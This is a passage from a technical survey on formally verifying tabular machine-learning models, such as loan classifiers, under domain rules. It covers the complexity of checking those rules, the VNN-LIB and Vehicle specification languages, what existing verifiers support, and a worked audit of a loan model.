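Here "robust" means that the model classifies a loan correctly and still does so after any allowed change. On the written-off loans in Lending Club, the combined attack left STG with 53.6% accuracy, and an older, slower attack left it with 53.0%. No sound verifier could therefore certify more than 53.0% of these loans under the same conditions, and the share that is actually robust might be far lower. For RLN, a verifier could certify almost none of them.

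The comparison works only if the certificate covers every change the attack can make. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 could hold for most loans even if an attack with a limit of 0.5 succeeds on nearly all of them. The comparison still works if the certificate covers more than the attack does, for example a whole box that includes impossible records.

The set of inputs an attack searches may not match the set a certificate covers. FraudBench recalculates the instalment after enforcing the limit of 0.1, so the instalment may change by more than 0.1 and leave the box that a certificate would cover. The 2024 attack also repairs records after enforcing its limit. The sets may treat categories differently, too. If all features run from 0 to 1, changing a one-hot category moves two features by 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.41, which a limit of 0.5 forbids. CaFA limits only numeric features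 and lets categories change freely. A certificate from randomized smoothing can't be compared with any of these results, because it applies to the smoothed model, which none of the attacks tested.

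## What a general method would have to handle

Every method so far accepts only some models, properties and rules. A general one would accept any of them. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a row of the raw table, $\phi$ the preprocessing that rescales and encodes it, and $f$ the model. The rules $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n$ use the table's own columns and units. For a property $P$ of single records, the method has to decide whether

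$$\xi_1(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \cdots \wedge \xi_n(\mathbf{x}) \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(\mathbf{x},\, f(\phi(\mathbf{x}))\big) \qquad \text{for every } \mathbf{x}.$$

A general method should return either a proof, with a list of the rules it depends on, or a valid record that violates the property, and it should finish soon enough to be useful. Individual fairness requires the same kind of statement about pairs of records, and group fairness requires a probability. Recourse for a whole group requires showing that "for every applicant, some reachable record is approved", which a search for one bad record cannot settle.

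### Raw columns and encoded features

People write rules about years and dollars, but most verifiers work on $\phi(\mathbf{x})$. If preprocessing only rescales numbers, substitution converts a rule exactly, as in the earlier example with schooling and age. Other steps lose information. Suppose a model reads age only as a band, the youngest being 17 to 25, and a rule requires holders of a doctorate to be at least 24. A careless converter might test the rule at the band's lower end and forbid doctorates in the whole band. The new rule would be false, since a 25-year-old can have a doctorate. A correct conversion allows an encoded record $\mathbf{z}$ whenever at least one valid raw record produces it:

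$$\xi_\phi(\mathbf{z}) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \text{some } \mathbf{x} \text{ satisfies every rule and has } \phi(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{z}.$$

Preprocessing can also add columns. Simonetto and colleagues point out that a lender may compute extra features that the applicant never sees. If a model's inputs include open accounts, total accounts and the ratio of the two, the ratio adds a nonlinear equality constraint that the raw table did not have.

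One remedy is to store the preprocessing in the model file, so that the file takes raw columns as input. The rules then need no conversion, and counterexamples come out in years and dollars. But the verifier has to support every preprocessing step, including the lookup that turns a category into 0/1 features.

### Finding one valid record can be hard

When the rules can be arbitrary, even deciding whether a valid record can exist is hard, because any SAT problem can be written as a table with one yes/no column per variable and one rule per clause. The valid records are then exactly the solutions of the SAT problem. A program that could always tell quickly whether a valid record exists could therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, and most researchers believe no such program is possible.

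Contradictions can be hard to spot because they may involve many rules at once. Consider five rules about loan applicants:

- Every applicant has a job or owns a home.
- Applicants with a job have a guarantor.
- Homeowners have a guarantor.
- Nobody with a job has a guarantor.
- No homeowner has a guarantor.

Any four of these allow some applicants, but all five together exclude everyone.

A computer can solve this example quickly because a fast algorithm exists for yes/no columns when each rule has at most two parts. The problem becomes hard in general when rules have three parts, or when columns have three categories, even if every rule is as simple as "husbands are male". For example, deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map is as hard as SAT. That problem can be written as a table with one column per country, the values red, green and blue, and a rule for each border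 that forbids the two countries from sharing a colour.

The yearly verification competition includes a benchmark based on the same reduction, but it puts the clauses in the network instead of in the rules. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 small networks, each built from a random SAT problem with 2 to 100 variables. One output reaches 1 only if the input satisfies every clause, and a second output becomes positive if any input is not 0 or 1. Half of the problems are built to have a solution, so the organisers can check the verifiers' answers.

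Verification can be hard even for a trivial model if the rules encode the clauses of a SAT formula. Suppose a model refuses everyone, and the property to verify is that it approves every valid applicant. A counterexample exists exactly when a valid record exists, so the verifier has to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. A verifier can find the lowest score of a linear model on a box in one pass over the features, but with arbitrary rules it may have to solve a SAT problem first. Rules make less difference in principle for ReLU networks, because verifying them is already NP-complete on a box without rules.

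In practice, one past application that satisfies every rule proves that valid records exist. Deciding whether one exists can still be hard when a query covers only some applicants, for example those under 25 with a mortgage and no job. The past applications may include no such person, and a solver then has to search for a valid record that fits.

Probability guarantees are harder still, because they require adding up all the valid records instead of finding one. Boetius and colleagues note that their problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT problem, even when the inputs are uniform on a box. Rules add a second counting problem, which is to compute the probability that a record is valid. Even two-part rules are no longer easy here, because counting their solutions is as hard as counting those of any SAT problem, as Valiant showed in 1979.

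### Formulas that fix a column

The instalment formula contains a division, but for a fixed term one can remove it. For a 36-month loan, with amount $L$, monthly rate $R$ and instalment $I$,

$$I\,\big((1+R)^{36} - 1\big) = L\,R\,(1+R)^{36}.$$

This uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the right-hand side multiplies 38 factors that contain variables, so it is still far from linear.

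If a formula determines one column from the others, as with a loan's instalment, the preprocessing step can calculate that column instead of taking it as an input. No input can then break the formula. To allow for rounding, the preprocessing step can add an error of up to, say, five cents in either direction. The verifier still has to handle the formula, but as part of the model, where several verifiers can bound nonlinear functions. One competition benchmark, about electricity grids, already has sines and cosines inside the network.

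This works only for rules that fix a column exactly. When rules can multiply whole numbers, no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a valid record exists. This follows from the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. The question is decidable for real tables because every column has a limited range, but trying every combination of values is rarely feasible.

### What the specification languages accept

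Neural network verifiers share a query language, VNN-LIB. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its grammar and exact meaning. A query declares one or more networks and lists conditions on their inputs, outputs and, if needed, intermediate values. The verifier looks for inputs that satisfy all the conditions.

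The conditions can compare any two expressions built with addition, subtraction and multiplication, and join comparisons with "and" or "or". This covers most of the rules for Adult and Lending Club:

- "Open accounts never exceed total accounts" is a single comparison.
- "Husbands are male" becomes "husband equals 0 or female equals 0", because the language has no "if".
- The instalment formula fits once the division is gone, though someone has to write out the power as a product.
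- Individual fairness fits too, since a query can declare the same network twice. Marking the two copies as equal lets the solver reuse its bounds.

The language has no probabilities and no way to express "for every applicant there is some change", so group fairness and recourse for a whole group need more than one query or a different tool. Categories must be numbers, and all columns in one input array must have the same numeric type. If whole numbers and decimals are in separate arrays, a rule cannot compare them, because the standard does not convert between types. A query may instead declare everything as a real number, but the solver may then ignore the rounding in the deployed model, which Roy and colleagues acknowledge can make a proof unsound. Whole-number columns also lose their type this way, so "age is a whole number from 17 to 90" has to be written as an "or" with 74 alternatives.

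It is less clear what the previous version allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues say its arithmetic was the same as the new version's. Both report that it had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted different variants.

Vehicle is a higher-level language that compiles specifications into solver queries. Its developers use the term *embedding gap* for the distance between rules in everyday units and queries about encoded inputs. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the queries that verifiers accept often cannot contain "or", so one property may have to become many queries. Twenty tabular rules of the form "not A, or B" have $2^{20}$ combinations of alternatives, or about a million, although many of them contradict each other. The VNN-LIB Python package has a function that expands properties into such combinations.

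An early edition of Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* also required linear conditions, which would exclude the instalment formula. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists Marabou as the only supported verifier. In 2023, the project rejected α,β-CROWN, the competition's current winner, because it ran on only one operating system and had no proper releases.

### What the verifiers accept

Marabou accepts linear equations and inequalities between any of its variables, so it can handle linear rules between columns. *Marabou 2.0* also reports support for more than ten types of nonlinear constraint. α,β-CROWN includes the clipping method of Zhou and colleagues, which can use linear rules from any source.

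PyRAT, which came third in 2026, represents inputs by *zonotopes*, in which each feature is a central value plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Two features that share an unknown vary together, which a box cannot express. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations between the unknowns and, since 2024, linear inequalities. A rule such as "open accounts never exceed total accounts" is one such inequality, and a network's linear layers leave it unchanged.

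Some tools accept much less. SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples, reads only each input's lower and upper limits from a query. Agate could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it. The VNN-LIB Solver Database lists the self-reported features of each registered verifier, so users can search for one that supports, for example, polynomial arithmetic.

The 2026 competition scored 30 benchmarks, covering images, aircraft, control systems, power grids, databases and text. None of them uses census, credit or insurance records, so the results don't show how well verifiers handle rules between the columns of a table. The nearest match may be a new test of aircraft collision networks for monotonicity, a property that relates two inputs to each other. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, but most of those problems use boxes, which bound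 each input variable separately.

The competition used to let a counterexample violate the input conditions by a small tolerance, but the input must now satisfy every condition exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the conditions changes the problem, since a query without a solution may gain one. Any tolerance that a tabular equation needs, such as the one for the instalment formula, therefore has to be part of the condition itself.

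### Which methods handle which rules

The table shows whether each family of methods can restrict its guarantee to records that satisfy a given kind of rule. "Exact" means the method can use the rule as written, and "approximate" means it has to use a weaker rule or a sample. Each entry describes the best method in the family, and most tools support less.

| Rule | Exact solvers | Bound methods | Smoothing | Probability methods | Enumeration |
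|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of one feature | Exact | Exact | Unsupported | Exact | Exact |
| Whole numbers | Exact | Approximate | Unsupported | Exact | Exact |
| One-hot categories | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Husbands are male | Exact | Exact | Exact in theory | Exact | Exact |
| Open accounts ≤ total accounts | Exact | Exact | Unsupported | Exact | Exact |
| Minimum age for a doctorate | Exact | Exact | Unsupported | Exact | Exact |
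| Instalment formula | Approximate | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Any rule that a program can check | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Approximate | Exact |

Enumeration works only for short lists, such as the reachable records of one applicant, but it seems best there because a program that lists every record can delete the invalid ones. Probability methods can also discard invalid records after sampling, but they give a weaker guarantee.

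The methods in the last four columns handle the instalment formula by calculating the instalment from the other quantities. Smoothing then adds noise only to those quantities, and the lender has to run the same calculation before the model in deployment. A similar step could repair noisy copies that break other rules, for instance by lowering the number of open accounts to the total number of accounts. This keeps impossible applicants out of the vote, but the certificate still has to cover neighbouring inputs that are impossible, so the open-accounts rule is marked as unsupported in the table.

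The entries say nothing about speed, and an exact solver may never finish on a large network.

### Recording which rules a proof used

Solvers can help an analyst find out whether a proof depends on a doubtful rule. The analyst gives each rule $\xi_i$ a switch $s_i$, passes "if $s_i$ then $\xi_i$" to the solver, and runs it under the assumption that every switch is on. If there is no solution, many SAT and SMT solvers can return a set of switches that is enough to rule one out. The proof doesn't need the rules whose switches are outside that set.

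Bound methods give similar information through their multipliers, because a rule with a multiplier of zero has no effect on the bound. If a proof splits the box, the list must include every rule that has a positive multiplier in at least one part, and every rule the program used to shrink or discard a part.

A VNN-LIB solver returns only "unsatisfiable" or a solution, so a program that relies on the standard has to find which rules a proof needs by removing them one at a time, as Yu and colleagues do for explanations. If either of two rules is enough to complete the proof, the program keeps whichever it tries to remove second, so it should try to remove the doubtful rules first.

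Probability guarantees offer no such shortcut, because they depend on every rule that shapes the population.

### An audit of a loan model

Consider again the borrower with 9 open accounts out of 10. An auditor wants to prove that the lender would still approve the loan if each number changed by up to 2. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, the model's score is total accounts minus open accounts plus 0.5, and that it approves positive scores. In VNN-LIB, with `X[0,0]` for open accounts, `X[0,1]` for total accounts and `Y[0,0]` for the score, the conditions are:

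```
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 7.0) (<= X[0,0] 11.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 8.0) (<= X[0,1] 12.0)))
(assert (<= X[0,0] X[0,1]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The third line is the rule, and the last asks for a refusal. The audit could go as follows:

1. Save the model file, with its preprocessing, and a file of rules in raw units. Give each rule a name and the reason why it should hold.
2. Test the rules on past applications. A person looks at every application that breaks one. If at least one application satisfies them all, the rules do not contradict each other.
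3. Run the query without any rules. The verifier returns 11 open accounts out of 8, with a score of −2.5.
4. Check this record against the rule file. It breaks the rule that open accounts never exceed total accounts, so add that rule and run the query again. The lowest possible score is now 0.5, and the verifier returns a proof.
5. Check that the proof is not vacuous. Replace the last line with a condition that at least one number differs from the original record, and require whole numbers. A borrower with 9 open accounts out of 11 satisfies the query, so the proof covers someone other than the original applicant.
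6. Try to remove each rule that the proof used. Here there is only one, and without it the counterexample returns.
7. Store the query, the result, the rule and the record from step 5.

The list of rules stays short because the auditor starts with none and adds one only when a counterexample breaks it. If the counterexample in step 4 had broken no rule, the auditor would have run the deployed model on it to make sure the failure was not a rounding error in the verifier, and then reported the counterexample.

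Vehicle already does part of this. It saves its query plan, the result and any counterexamples, and it can detect whether the network or dataset has changed since the proof. An audit would check the rule file for changes in the same way.

A second verifier is a sensible precaution. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model, but they can check a proof only if the solver writes it out step by step. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

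The stored list of rules becomes useful when someone finds an exception. Suppose the lender starts counting joint accounts as open accounts but not in the total. A borrower can then have more open accounts than total accounts, which breaks a rule on the list, and the auditor can look up and rerun every proof that used that rule.
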